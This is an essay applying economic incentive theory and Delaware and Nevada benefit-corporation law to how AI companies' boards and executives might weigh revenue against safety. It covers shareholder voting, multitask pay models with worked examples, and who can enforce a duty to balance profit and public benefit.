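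Even conscientious shareholders may end up with a polluting company. Suppose investors expect the company to earn $100 cleanly, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it, intending to pollute and earn $150. Each small shareholder reasons that one sale will not decide the outcome, and accepts. The bid succeeds even if most shareholders would have voted against it. Nobody has a financial reason to buy a polluting company and clean it up, since they would pay at least $150 for a business that would then earn $100. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They note that court decisions and takeover defences have weakened it in the United States, partly by forcing bidders to win a vote.

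Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they point to a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some that may lower the company's market value. Such campaigns are hard to explain if investors care only about returns.

But a vote may not produce a clear instruction. *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies* (Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg, 2023) describes three hypothetical investors choosing among a plan that maximises profit, a greener plan and one that treats workers better.

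| Investor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profit | Green | Workers |
| 2 | Green | Workers | Profit |
| 3 | Workers | Profit | Green |

Two of the three prefer profit to green, two prefer green to workers, and two prefer workers to profit. Whichever plan the company adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others, so the order of voting can decide the result. If the chair puts profit against green first, profit wins and then loses to workers. If the chair puts green against workers first, green wins and then loses to profit.

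Meirowitz and colleagues find that this problem need not arise when investors care about profit and only one social goal. Once the company rules out plans that are worse on both counts, it can rank the rest from most profitable to most socially beneficial. Under their assumptions about what investors want, the plan that the middle voter prefers will beat any other in a majority vote. An AI company could therefore get a stable answer by asking shareholders to weigh only revenue and safety. If it also asked about energy use and lost jobs, whoever controlled the agenda might have considerable influence over the result, although the majority's wishes would still limit that influence.

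Hart and Zingales accept that market value might be the better goal in practice if shareholders' social preferences differ widely. They also worry that directors could disguise self-interest as ethics. A more basic limitation is that only shareholders vote. People who might be harmed by an unsafe model would depend on the consciences of investors who profit from it. At Anthropic, the founders' majority would normally decide the vote.

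### Deciding without a single score

*Stakeholder Agency and Social Welfare* (Mitchell, Weaver and colleagues, 2016) argues against Jensen's claim that a company needs one objective if its managers are to choose rationally. Mitchell (2017) summarises the argument in *Managing and Accounting for Multiple Stakeholders*, citing psychological research suggesting that people hold several values they cannot convert into one another, and still make decisions when those values conflict. Managers can presumably do the same.

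The company they describe works like a marketplace. Employees, customers, investors and others offer resources and ask for something in return, and managers arrange trades among them. Managers have more ways to reach a deal when they can bargain over several goals. For example, a safety researcher might accept a lower salary in exchange for a promise of enough computing power to test the company's models, and managers who could offer only money might lose that researcher to another employer.

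Mitchell also proposes that companies adopt accounts like those of partnerships, an idea from a 2015 paper he wrote with Freeman and others. Ordinary company accounts make it awkward to pay a share of the profits to people who are not shareholders, but partnership accounts can separate a person's share of ownership from their share of income. A company could use similar accounts to record what each group contributed and adjust that group's reward, although Mitchell doubts that managers will adopt them soon.

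Jensen could reply that his own rule already permits many of these bargains. If the promise of computing power costs less than the salary it saves, a board that maximises long-run value will make that promise too. The two approaches differ only when the promise costs shareholders more than it brings them. Bargaining may then produce a decision, but the result will depend partly on who has something the company needs. Outsiders who know that managers followed the agreed procedure cannot tell whether they gave safety enough weight, unless the procedure required managers to record their reasons or meet a minimum standard. Bystanders have nothing to trade, so they face the same difficulty as in Blair and Stout's theory.

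### Harms that no price reflects

The strongest reason to include bystanders comes from the economics Jensen relied on. His claim that society does best when every firm maximises its value holds only if there are no monopolies or externalities, which are unpriced costs or benefits to people outside a transaction. A monopolist can raise its profits by selling less at a higher price, even though its customers lose more than it gains. A factory that pays nothing for the pollution it causes will pollute too much.

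Limited liability makes the problem worse for very large harms. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but the company's victims generally cannot claim the shareholders' houses or savings. A company can therefore pay for damage only up to the value of what it owns.

Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion. Releasing a model now would raise the company's value to $52 billion, while waiting for more safety tests would leave it unchanged. An early release carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $500 billion, and the tests would remove that danger. The expected harm from releasing now is $5 billion, more than twice the $2 billion gain.

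If the law makes the company pay for as much of the damage as it can afford, an accident would cost shareholders all $52 billion. They have a 99% chance of keeping it, so their shares are worth an expected $51.48 billion, and the early release makes them $1.48 billion better off on average. Outsiders bear $5 billion of expected harm and receive only $0.52 billion in expected compensation. The table compares this with two other rules, ignoring any damage an accident would do to the company's own business.

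| Rule | Shareholders ($bn) | Outsiders ($bn) | Everyone ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays nothing | +2.00 | −5.00 | −3.00 |
| It pays up to the value of its assets | +1.48 | −4.48 | −3.00 |
| Someone pays all the damage at shareholders' expense | −3.00 | 0 | −3.00 |

The early release is equally bad for society under all three rules, but it is bad for shareholders only if the company must pay in full. If the company pays only up to the value of its assets, shareholders will favour the early release when it adds more than about $0.5 billion to the company's value, but society benefits only when it adds more than $5 billion. Between those figures, a board that maximised the company's value would choose a release that harms society, even if it were honest and judged the risk correctly.

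Critics of stakeholder governance reply that the law should correct the incentive and leave the board's purpose alone. A regulator could require the tests. Legislators could require insurance, and an insurer that charged the expected cost of the harm would make the early release a loss for shareholders. Such rules also bind competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein agree that one cautious AI developer does little good if its rivals rush ahead. Hart and Zingales describe a company that may lose its whole market to a dirtier rival if it behaves well, so its shareholders must decide whether to do a smaller amount of harm themselves. An industry-wide rule might solve that problem where a change in one company's purpose cannot.

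The critics are largely right where good rules exist, but rules can be weak or arrive late. Even if victims could prove which model had harmed them, the company in the example could pay only about a tenth of the damage, and insurers might refuse to cover the rest. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect regulators to know less than the companies they oversee and to struggle with research that can move abroad. They also fear that governments competing for military AI will have little wish to restrain it. Hart and Zingales observe that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into regulation. The directors of an AI company, by contrast, can ask for test results before a release and delay the release, which may be the last chance to prevent a harm that no payment could put right.

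They may not take that chance, however. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that a benefit corporation, which is much like a PBC, can treat the public as a "mere pretext" while it pursues profit. Like Bebchuk and Tallarita, they worry that an unusual company structure will lull regulators into doing less.

If the company in the example releases its model early, there is a 99% chance that no accident will happen. Investors will see the extra revenue, but the outsiders who bore the risk may never learn of that risk. If they did, they would have no agreed standard for how much risk was too much, and no power to remove the directors who took it. The possible harm to outsiders is a strong reason to make safety one of a board's goals, but doing so does not give anyone a way to hold the board accountable for safety.

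## What incentive theory predicts when revenue is easy to measure and safety is not

Directors rarely test models or negotiate sales themselves. They hire executives to do it and set the criteria for their bonuses, promotions and dismissals. Incentive theory, a branch of economics, studies such arrangements. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is its standard account of people with more than one task.

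"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils in whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both effects are plausible, and the paper's model shows when the harm from neglect outweighs the benefit of harder work. At an AI company, revenue is like the test score because it is easy to measure, and safety is like curiosity because it is not.

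### One manager and two tasks

Suppose a manager puts t1 units of effort into raising revenue and t2 units into making the company's models safer. Each unit of revenue effort is worth B1 to the company, and each unit of safety effort B2. C(t1, t2) is the manager's fatigue and lost time from both kinds of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a manager on a fixed salary will still do some of each.

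The board cannot see either kind of effort. It can measure revenue but not safety. Revenue equals t1 plus luck, such as a rival's bad quarter. The luck averages zero and has variance s, so a large s makes revenue a poor guide to effort.

The manager receives a salary plus a times the revenue figure. If a is 0.3, an extra dollar of revenue adds 30 cents to the manager's pay. The bonus makes the manager's pay depend partly on luck, which most people dislike, so the board has to offer a higher salary to make up for it. In the model, the extra salary is ½ × r × s × a², where r measures how strongly the manager dislikes risk and s is the variance in the revenue figure due to luck. This cost grows with the square of the bonus rate, which is why even a board that cared only about revenue would not give the manager all of each extra dollar.

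The size of the salary only moves money between the company and the manager. The board therefore looks for the bonus rate that makes their combined gain as large as possible:

B1 × t1 + B2 × t2 − C(t1, t2) − ½ × r × s × a²

### The best bonus for revenue

The manager increases each kind of effort until the burden of one more unit equals the pay for it. An extra unit of revenue effort earns *a*, while an extra unit of safety effort earns nothing. On a fixed salary, the manager would do both only until more work stopped being enjoyable.

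The effect of the board raising the bonus depends on three numbers. C11 is the rate at which further revenue effort gets costlier as the manager does more of it, and C22 is the same rate for safety effort. C12 is how much one more unit of revenue effort adds to the cost of the next unit of safety effort. The tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive and complements if it is negative.

A manager who does one more unit of revenue work will cut safety work by C12/C22 units, because that brings the cost of the next unit of safety effort back to zero. The company gains B1 from the revenue work and loses B2 × C12/C22 in safety, and the manager bears an extra cost of *a*. The net gain is therefore B1 − *a* − B2 × C12/C22.

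Raising a by a small amount increases revenue effort by 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) times that amount, and it increases the cost of risk by r × s × a times that amount. At the best bonus the two effects cancel, so:

(B1 − a − B2 × C12/C22) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = r × s × a

Solving for a gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, which holds as long as the manager does some of both tasks:

**a = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × s × (C11 − C12²/C22))**

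The numerator is the value of a unit of effort spent on revenue, minus the value of the safety effort it displaces. The denominator reflects the cost of motivating people with money. It is large when managers strongly dislike risk, when revenue depends heavily on luck, or when a bigger bonus produces little extra work.

The formula for the revenue bonus includes B2, the value of safety. A board that cannot measure safety cannot reward it, so it can use pay only to reduce the reward for neglecting safety.

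### What happens to safety effort

Let C11, C22, B1 and r × s all equal 1, and suppose a manager on a fixed salary would do 1 unit of each kind of work. If the tasks are substitutes with C12 = 0.5, a board that values safety as much as revenue should set a bonus of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.29. The table gives the resulting efforts for this and other cases.

| Tasks | Value of safety (B2) | Best bonus | Revenue effort | Safety effort |
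|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0 | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Substitutes | 1 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Substitutes | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complements (C12 = −0.5) | 1 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.57 |

In the second row, the board values the two goals equally and makes no mistake, yet the manager does less safety work than on a fixed salary. The board accepts this because it values the extra 0.38 units of revenue effort more than the lost 0.19 units of safety effort. If it could see both efforts and pay for each, it would ask for 1.67 units of each. Because it lacks a measure of safety, it gets only about half the safety effort it would like.

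A board that leaves safety out when it sets the bonus does worse than one that accounts for it. If safety is worth as much as revenue but the board sets the bonus at 0.57, as though safety were worthless, the combined gain is the same as with no bonus. If safety is worth twice as much, that bonus makes the combined gain smaller than it would be with no bonus.

The same arithmetic distinguishes the problem of missing rankings from that of missing measures. A charter that puts safety first in effect raises B2. In the example, raising B2 from 0 to 2 eliminates the bonus and lifts safety effort from 0.62 to 1. Raising B2 further would require a negative bonus, which would cut the manager's pay whenever revenue rose. Managers could easily defeat that by letting sales slip, so in practice the bonus can't go below zero. Once it reaches zero, ranking safety higher can't increase safety effort through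 pay, and the amount of safety work depends on how much people will do without extra pay.

### When safety loses

The model implies that measured revenue will crowd out unmeasured safety under five conditions:

- Revenue work makes safety work costlier. If C12 were zero, managers would do 1 unit of safety work however large the revenue bonus.
- Rewards for revenue are strong. In the example with substitutes, each 0.1 added to the bonus removes about 0.07 units of safety effort. Promotion and job security have the same effect as cash if they depend on revenue.
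- Measures of safety are poor, so the board cannot offset the revenue bonus with a safety bonus.
- Managers have little unpaid motivation to work on safety. If they would do only 0.3 units on a fixed salary, a revenue bonus of 0.57 would end their safety work altogether.
- The same person is responsible for both tasks.

The first two conditions are necessary, because a bonus cannot draw effort away from safety if none is offered or if the tasks do not compete. The others determine how bad the damage is and how easily the board can repair it.

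More accurate accounts can also reduce safety effort. If revenue involved no luck, the best bonus for a board that valued both goals equally would rise from 0.29 to 0.5, and safety effort would fall from 0.81 to 0.67, though the company as a whole would still gain.

Safety work can be a substitute for revenue work or a complement to it, depending on the type. Six months of testing may take up engineers and computers that could have been used to build a new product, so the two compete. A tool that traces why a model gave a wrong answer might help engineers find both dangerous behaviour and ordinary bugs, which would make the tasks complements.

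Some safety work also raises revenue. If customers pay more for a model that keeps their data private, revenue partly measures work on privacy, so a revenue bonus rewards it. The theory therefore predicts that companies will do much better at the kinds of safety their customers notice than at preventing harm to people who aren't customers.

### Flat pay and fixed rules

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output. One of their examples is home renovation, where delays are common and disruptive but contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the completion date more easily than courtesy or attention to detail, which a builder in a hurry might neglect.

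In this version of the model, workers have a single pool of attention that they can move freely between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, draws all their attention away from the unmeasured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk.

Suppose an AI company has two managers who will each happily give 2 units of attention for a salary. The board asks them to split their time evenly and gets 2 units of revenue work and 2 of safety work in total. If the board adds a small revenue bonus, it gets no safety work.

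This case for flat pay assumes that managers will follow the board's request when they have nothing to gain by ignoring it. A manager who found new products slightly more interesting than safety tests would lose no pay by favoring the products. Flat pay also gives up the extra effort on revenue that a bonus would have produced.

Employers can also restrict the competing activity. Many offices ban personal phone calls during working hours because a ban is much easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the harder it is to measure how well someone does their main job, the more of these competing activities the employer should forbid. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. An AI company might forbid any release until outside testers have reported. It could check whether staff had obeyed this rule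 without knowing how safe the model was.

### Separate jobs

The company with two managers could instead give one of them all the revenue work and the other all the safety work. It could then pay the first a bonus without reducing safety work, since that manager would have none to neglect. If the cost of extra effort and the risk are as in the earlier example, the best bonus is 0.5 and the first manager does 2.5 units of revenue work. The second still does 2 units of safety work for a salary, so the company gets half a unit more revenue work than before and the same amount of safety work.

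Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version for two identical workers and many small tasks. The workers should not share responsibility for any task. If one is to work harder than the other, that worker should have the tasks that are easiest to measure and the stronger incentives.

A safety team can also improve decisions by arguing for safety. Tirole (1993) suggests in *The Internal Organization of Government* that advocates for particular causes may produce better information about a policy's advantages and drawbacks than officials who try to represent everyone. This could explain why governments have separate ministries with conflicting aims.

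But separation may also have a drawback. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the collapse of the US housing market, policymakers reorganised the agencies involved to give each a sharper focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which unclear priorities harm performance, but keeping competing missions in one organisation can still be better because the tasks need coordination. At an AI company, safety staff who worked apart from the engineers might learn of a dangerous capability too late to change the design.

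Giving revenue and safety to separate managers also moves the conflict up a level without ending it. When the safety manager wants to delay a release and the revenue manager objects, someone above them has to choose. If that person's pay or job depends on revenue, the original problem returns. The chief executive and the board cannot fully delegate either task unless someone else has the final say on safety.

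### Better measures of safety

An organisation with several goals can still give its staff strong incentives. Tirole points out in the 1993 paper that if it could measure every goal and had explicit weights for them, it could reward staff as effectively as an organisation that pursued only profit. Government agencies usually lack some of the measures, the weights or both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula covers the case where a board can measure both tasks, but only imperfectly. The next table applies it to the example with substitutes, where the board values safety and revenue equally. "Four times as noisy" means that a measure has four times the variance.

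| Measure of safety | Revenue bonus | Safety bonus | Revenue effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | none | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Four times as noisy as revenue | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| As accurate as revenue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Even the noisy measure restores the manager's safety effort to its level under a fixed salary. The board also pays a larger revenue bonus than before, because it no longer has to limit the bonus to protect safety.

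The table assumes that errors in the safety measure are random, but staff may learn to raise the score without improving safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own rating. A board that paid a large bonus for passing safety tests might get models that passed the tests but were no safer. If managers can manipulate a measure, the board should reward it less.

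### Careers and unclear missions

Even if a board abolishes bonuses, executives still want promotion or a better job elsewhere, and they know that other people judge their talent by their results. Tirole's 1993 paper includes an early version of a model of these career concerns that he was developing with the economist Mathias Dewatripont. The model built on earlier work by Holmstrom.

In the simplest case, a manager's result this year is the sum of talent and effort, and employers can see only the total. Next year they will pay according to how talented they think the manager is, so the manager works hard to look talented, even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so they are not fooled on average, but a manager who slacked off would look less talented than they are.

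Concern for their future careers can motivate managers only if employers can see the results of their work and those results reveal something about ability. Managers must also care enough about their future to find the effort worthwhile. In AI safety, results reveal little about ability. Suppose that half of all executives are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 3% chance. After a year without an accident, the probability that a given executive is careful rises to about 50.5%. After ten such years it is only about 55%. A prospective employer would learn much more from a decade of revenue figures.

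Expectations about which results matter can also be self-fulfilling. In one of Tirole's examples, universities select students by their mathematics grades, so students neglect Latin. Universities can then learn little about ability from Latin grades and are right to ignore them. If universities selected by Latin grades instead, students could just as easily neglect mathematics. Similarly, managers who expect to be judged on revenue will concentrate on it, and outsiders will then learn little from their safety record about what they could have achieved.

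A manager might still divide their effort if they had to succeed at both goals to prove their ability. But if one success is enough, concentrating on a single goal is safer than risking two mediocre results. In some versions of the model, a manager can balance the two goals, but even a slight private preference for one leads them to pursue it alone.

Outsiders may also be unsure which goal the manager is pursuing. They will then give less credit for success and less blame for failure, because each is weaker evidence of the manager's talent. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, and that "fuzzy" missions, where outsiders do not know which goals officials are pursuing, weaken them further.

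This supports part of the old argument that a manager with two masters answers to neither, since an AI company's executives could excuse poor revenue by hinting that they were concentrating on safety. The model predicts that executives will therefore work less hard, but it does not show that they will enrich themselves.

Dewatripont and colleagues also conclude that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. The law does almost the opposite for PBCs, giving directors with several goals more discretion.

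Their work gives another reason to separate jobs, because specialised officials have stronger career incentives. Professional standards can help too. Tirole observes that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission emphasise the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. Safety researchers who want their peers' respect may similarly keep working on problems that bring their employer no revenue.

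But a strong sense of mission can crowd out other goals. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who argued that US diplomats would take little interest in the security of their embassies because it was not central to diplomacy. A shared idea of what good diplomats do would be enough to make them neglect safety, even without a bonus for doing so.

### A company that serves everyone

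*Corporate Governance* (Tirole, 2000) applies both kinds of incentive to the stakeholder company. Tirole does not object to its aims, and defines corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers take account of everyone the company affects. The difficulty is finding incentives that would make managers do this.

To reward managers for benefiting employees, suppliers and customers, a board would need to measure those benefits. Accountants do not calculate them, and nothing like a share price reflects how today's decisions will affect workers in future. The number of layoffs is an imperfect substitute. If the board rewards profit instead, managers will neglect these other benefits. Tirole infers that a stakeholder company should generally pay its managers a fixed salary, and notes that French, German and Japanese companies tended to tie managers' pay less closely to performance.

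Better measurement would not necessarily justify stakeholder governance. Tirole notes that if anyone could measure a company's effects on other people, contracts could make it pay for the harm, and there would be no objection to running it for its shareholders. A reliable measure of AI safety would help regulators and insurers as well as boards, but it would not fully solve the problem of harms larger than the company's assets.

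Managers on fixed salaries still have to decide what to pursue. Charities handle this by hiring idealists who enjoy helping people, but Tirole thinks it would be naive to expect the same of most organisations. Whether AI companies are more like charities in this respect is an empirical question. In the numerical example, the answer would determine whether staff on a fixed salary did 1 unit of safety work or 0.3.

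Tirole's model of shared control applies more directly to a divided board. Two companies jointly own a factory that makes a part for both, and each can spend money investigating whether the factory's proposed design suits its needs. If one finds a flaw, it needs the other's consent to change the design. The other will agree if it has investigated and found that the change would help it too, but otherwise it will suspect a trick, and the more their interests conflict, the more suspicious it will be. That suspicion leaves neither company with much reason to investigate.

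Suppose half of an AI company's directors want faster growth, the other half want more safety, and any change to a release plan needs both groups' approval. A safety-minded director who studies the test results may still fail to persuade the others, and so may stop reading the results. Giving one group control would restore its reason to investigate, but its decisions would favour its own goal.

Tirole counts clearer incentives, faster decisions and easier access to investors' money as advantages of running a company for shareholders, but does not endorse a hard-line version of shareholder control. Such control still allows important harms to other people, and organisations with shared control appear to work well in some settings.

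### Overseers who undo one another's incentives

Government agencies often answer to several overseers who want different things. *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (Dixit, 1997) argues that this can leave their staff with weak incentives overall, because each overseer's rewards partly cancel the others'. *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (Dixit, 2002) compares incentive theory with case studies of public bodies.

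In the two-task example, suppose investors care only about revenue, mission guardians care only about safety, and both can measure the two tasks equally well. A single overseer who valued both goals would pay the manager 0.4 for each. When investors and guardians set rewards separately, each pays 0.625 for its own goal and deducts 0.375 for the other, because success at the other goal suggests that the manager's attention was elsewhere. The manager's net bonus for each goal is therefore 0.25, and effort on each falls from 1.27 to 1.17.

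If nobody can measure safety, a conflict between overseers may help. The table is based on the assumptions that the tasks are substitutes, that safety and revenue are equally valuable, and that guardians can cut the executives' bonuses.

| Who sets the revenue bonus | Net bonus | Revenue effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| One overseer who values both goals | 0.29 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
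| Investors and guardians separately | 0.20 | 1.27 | 0.87 |

The guardians push the bonus a little below what a single balanced overseer would set, but it is still much closer to the ideal than when investors set it alone. Such weak incentives would be a fault if the board could measure everything it wants, but they are close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when it cannot measure safety. The benefit depends on the guardians having real influence over pay and promotion. If they can only appoint directors, and those directors let investors' expectations determine the bonuses, the first row applies.

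Audits might allow stronger incentives without sacrificing safety. Tirole notes that a company can tie managers' pay to profit and audit their other tasks whenever profits are high. A manager who met the revenue target would then face an audit, and so would want the company's safety work to be in good order. *Incentives in Common Agency* extends the idea to several overseers who disagree, and finds that under certain assumptions about attitudes to risk, such audits can make managers treat their tasks as complements. But the auditors must be able to tell good safety work from bad, which is difficult in a company without a measure of safety.

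### Equity, competition and rare catastrophes

The formula for the revenue bonus assumes that the board controls the manager's reward. But an executive who owns many shares has a strong incentive to raise revenue even on a fixed salary, if investors respond to revenue. Shares can also discourage recklessness, because an accident might destroy the company's reputation and the executive's wealth with it.

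Holmstrom and Milgrom compare employees with people who own the business they run. Independent owners of Burger King and McDonald's restaurants paid at most 10% of sales to the parent company, so they kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, this difference arises because owners suffer if they let the restaurant's long-term value decline, which makes a strong incentive to sell less dangerous. An AI executive's shares would work the same way only for damage that eventually lowers the share price. The executive would not bear losses to outsiders beyond what the company can pay, and could avoid much of the remaining loss by selling early, if allowed to.

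Competition is also missing from the model. A company that offers flat pay to protect safety may lose its best product managers to a rival that offers bonuses. It may also lose customers if the rival releases its models sooner. Even if every employee had a fixed salary, the company would still have a strong incentive to increase revenue, and a board that feared for the company's survival might quietly start rewarding employees who increased it. But competitors also give a board a basis for comparison. Tirole points out that General Motors' managers are easier to judge when compared with Ford's. Boards could judge safety the same way if AI companies reported comparable tests or near misses.

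The largest gap concerns rare catastrophes. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where profit builds up from steady effort. A serious AI accident might happen once in decades or never, and until it did, careful and careless managers would have almost identical records. The board could threaten to dismiss a careless executive afterwards or take back a bonus, but by then the executive might have left, and no executive could repay more than a tiny part of a catastrophic loss. An incentive based on accidents would therefore be weak even if everyone could see them. The board would do better to reward earlier steps it can check, such as completing safety tests and fixing the dangers they reveal, if these make an accident less likely.

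## Who can enforce a duty to balance, and what boards did with the freedom

The incentive model shows how a board could get its executives to take safety seriously, but not why the board would want to. The law might give directors of a public benefit corporation a reason, since it requires them to balance profit against a public benefit. Whether that duty constrains them depends on who can sue and what a court would do. Boards have also had permission for decades to protect people other than shareholders, and their record shows how they have used it.

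### Delaware's duty, clause by clause

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code imposes the duty to balance on directors. Under Section 365(b), however, they owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects that person. If an AI company's charter promises safe AI, a patient harmed by its model cannot sue the directors for neglecting the promise.

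The same subsection protects directors from shareholders. A balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is very easy to meet. In the earlier example, an overseer could reject plan D because plan B scored higher on both goals. A court applying section 365(b) probably could not, because D was only a point behind on each and a sensible person might well approve it.

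Under section 365(c), owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest for a director. A director whose wealth depends on the share price can therefore count as disinterested when choosing between revenue and safety. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that, under the same subsection, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict, so a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for it. Founders who want directors to risk personal liability for neglecting the mission can write a harsher rule into the charter.

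Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue to enforce the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. At a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of stock, but going public would lower that to $2 million. Anthropic's public listing therefore made the threshold far easier for its shareholders to meet, and OpenAI's would do the same.

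A safety campaigner with $2 million could in principle buy enough Anthropic shares to sue, although the ordinary rules for suits on a company's behalf generally require plaintiffs to have held shares when the board made the disputed decision. But a shareholder who thinks the board spends too much on safety can sue just as easily, and large shareholders are more likely to have that complaint. Public officials may also have a role. Delaware's attorney general has promised to hold OpenAI to its safety responsibilities (Delaware News, 2025).

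Section 366 requires the board to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well the company promoted its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, reports facts based on those standards, and assesses its own success. An AI company's board could measure safety by the number of research papers its staff published and truthfully report that the number had doubled. The board does not have to publish the report or use an outside standard unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

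The statute gives shareholders some information about the public benefit but lets the board set the standard for judging it. A lawsuit is possible, but the test in section 365(b) makes it unlikely to succeed. Shareholders' strongest sanction is still their vote, which they can use to punish a board for too little safety or too little profit. The people the public benefit is meant to help have no vote and cannot sue over the balance.

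Few charters make up for these gaps. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of the stated purposes too vague and aspirational to have much legal force. A purpose such as "to improve health" gives a court almost nothing to compare with what the board did.

### The first ruling

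Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but its courts first ruled on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026. Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, decided a dispute over MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower had to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 and had failed to raise it. Two investment funds, which already owned about a quarter of its shares and $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million in return for the right to convert the debt into shares, which would raise their holding to nearly 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021.

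The board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. MPower's lawyer and its chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, and shareholders with more than half the stock asked for one. The committee approved the deal without a shareholder vote. Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock then sued.

Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available. Courts generally review such sales more strictly than under the business judgment rule. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to seek the best price, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. The court suggested that a stricter review might still apply to them, but *Decision of first impression*, by Reed Smith, points out that it did not explain what that review would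 involve.

The plaintiffs lost because they could not overcome section 365(b). Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court read the "sound judgment" test as forbidding only corporate waste, roughly giving away the company's assets for almost nothing. The plaintiffs had mainly complained that the committee did not search hard enough for a better deal, and had not challenged how it balanced their interests against the students'.

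This looks like Berle's railway, where directors stopped answering to shareholders without becoming accountable to passengers. MPower's shareholders could not use an argument that would have been open to them at an ordinary company, and its students still had no right to make an argument of their own. But the shareholders might have lost anyway. Simmerman and colleagues note that the court thought the committee's process would probably have passed a stricter review, and that other legal protections would probably have covered the directors too.

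The ruling also did not test the claim that matters most for AI safety, that a board gave its public benefit too little weight. A shareholder who made that claim would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the board's balance, which is hard when neither the statute nor a typical charter ranks the goals.

### Nevada's version and xAI

Nevada's law is stricter on paper. The table compares the two, using the Delaware Code and the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*.

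| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider seven factors, including workers, customers and the environment |
| Ranking of goals | None in the statute | None, unless the company states one |
| Duty to intended beneficiaries | None | None |
| Report | To shareholders, every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year |
| Standard | Chosen by the board | Written by an independent body that the company selects |
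| Who can sue over the duty | Shareholders above the threshold | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, 5% owners of a parent company, and anyone named in the articles or bylaws |

Nevada's reporting rules address part of Jensen's complaint about scorecards that give no score. The body that writes the standard for assessing the company must publish its criteria and the weight it gives to each, and it must have no material financial relationship with the company. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company materially failed to pursue its public benefit and, if so, how. But the company applies the standard to itself, and nobody has to audit the result. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* overstates the law when it reports that Nevada requires an outsider to assess compliance.

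Reporting duties are also easy to ignore. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports that benefit corporations in several states were supposed to publish, and found them for fewer than one company in ten. Many of the companies were small and new, and the laws were in their first years, so the study is weak evidence of how a large AI developer would behave. But it does show that a legal duty to publish may achieve little if nobody checks whether companies comply.

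Nevada's broader list of plaintiffs could matter more than its reports. A single director who thought the others were neglecting safety could sue. A company's articles could also give a named outside safety organisation the right to sue. Delaware's statute does not allow that, because every plaintiff must own shares. But Nevada does not allow damages for failing to create a public benefit, so a successful plaintiff could win little more than a court order and legal costs. Nevada law also gives directors the ordinary presumption that they acted properly.

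Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was formed in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). It became a benefit corporation and stated its purpose as having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". That wording comes almost unchanged from the statute's definition of a general public benefit and does not mention AI. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit status by May 2024.

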